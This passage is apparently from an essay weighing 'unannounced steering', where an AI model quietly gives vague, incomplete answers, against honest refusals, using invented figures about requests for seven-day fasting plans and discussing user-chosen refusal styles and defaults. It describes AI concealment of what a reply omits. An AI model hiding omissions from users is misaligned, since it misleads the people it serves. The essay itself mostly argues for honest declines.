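A defender of unannounced steering can still argue that honesty does too much harm. If an explicit refusal sends people to a forum that praises extreme fasting, a vague answer may keep them safer. Whether it does depends on a few quantities, and the invented numbers below show how they interact.

Suppose 1,000 adults ask for a seven-day fasting plan, and the assistant gives all of them either a vague answer or an explicit refusal. Some who get the vague answer think it is complete, and a share of these start the fast relying on it. Of those who notice the gap, 20% in every row turn to a worse source and start the fast. The last two columns count the people who start the fast badly informed.

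| Invented case | Take the vague answer as complete | Of these, start the fast | Turn to a worse source and fast after a stated no | Badly informed fasts: vague answer | Badly informed fasts: stated no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 10% | 20% | 140 | 200 |
| Vague answer fools more people | 90% | 10% | 20% | 110 | 200 |
| Vague answer reassures people | 60% | 30% | 20% | 260 | 200 |
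| Stated no comes with better help | 60% | 10% | 10% | 140 | 100 |

In the starting case, 60 people fast because they rely on the vague answer and 80 because they notice what it leaves out and go elsewhere, for a total of 140. With an explicit refusal, 200 people fast, so the vague answer looks safer.

If the vague answer fools more people, its lead grows but the result doesn't reverse. In the first three rows, a stated no and a gap the user notices are equally likely to send someone elsewhere, so the difference between the two replies has a simple form. Let *a* be the share who take the vague answer as complete, *f* the share of these who then fast, and *w* the share who fast after learning that the assistant has declined. For each person who asks, the vague answer adds

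*a* × (*f* − *w*)

badly informed fasts. A negative result means that it prevents some. The share of people fooled affects only the size of the difference. Its direction depends on whether a fooled person is more likely to fast than someone who knows the assistant has declined.

A company can influence both of those shares. A bland, friendly paragraph may make fasting sound harmless and raise *f*, while a plain warning would lower it. A stated no will probably send fewer people elsewhere if it comes with something useful, such as the signs that mean they should stop and the conditions that make fasting dangerous. In the last row, this help halves the number who go to a worse source, which makes the stated no the safer reply. If the other starting numbers stay the same, the two replies are equally safe when 14% go to a worse source after a stated no.

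Nobody should choose a policy based on invented numbers. Comparing a vague answer with a bare "I can't help with that" makes concealment look better than it is. It is more useful to compare the vague answer with the best honest reply a company can write.

The table also gives no weight to being misled, so the 540 people who, at the starting point, take the vague answer as complete and never fast are counted as unharmed. Someone who accepts the objections about honesty and respect would want the vague answer to prevent many more bad fasts before preferring it.

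### Letting users choose how the assistant declines

A company could add a setting that lets users choose a short no, a no with reasons, a no with a suggestion, or a change of subject with no comment. Claude's option to turn off automatic switching already gives users a limited choice of this kind.

Consent would answer much of the objection to unannounced steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision arguably supports her autonomy, though an honest method would still be better. Similarly, someone recovering from an eating disorder might ask an assistant to steer conversations away from fasting without mentioning it. The assistant would then be following the user's own rule.

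The setting would still leave the company to choose the default, which is a large decision because many users would never open the menu. In a study by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants leaned towards the options already ticked on their forms even when they knew why those options had been ticked. Most people will therefore get whichever way of declining the company makes the default. A company could ask new users to choose, but people who have never met a refusal have little idea what they would prefer, so it would make more sense to ask after the first one.

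The company would also have to describe the options honestly. Almost anyone would pick "gentle" over "blunt", but probably fewer would pick the same option if it were described as "the assistant may leave things out without telling you". The number who still chose it would be better evidence of what users want than ratings from people who didn't know what the reply had left out.

The assistant should explain when a symptom needs urgent care, whatever refusal style the user has chosen, because a person with an eating disorder might choose the shortest refusal to avoid any mention of help. A parent who prefers unannounced steering also can't consent to it for a teenager who uses the same account without knowing about the choice.

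A company could meet part of the demand for gentleness without hidden steering by having the assistant explain its limits early, as Ni and Yang propose for emotional conversations. For example, if the assistant said once that it wouldn't give instructions for long fasts, it wouldn't have to repeat the refusal in every reply.
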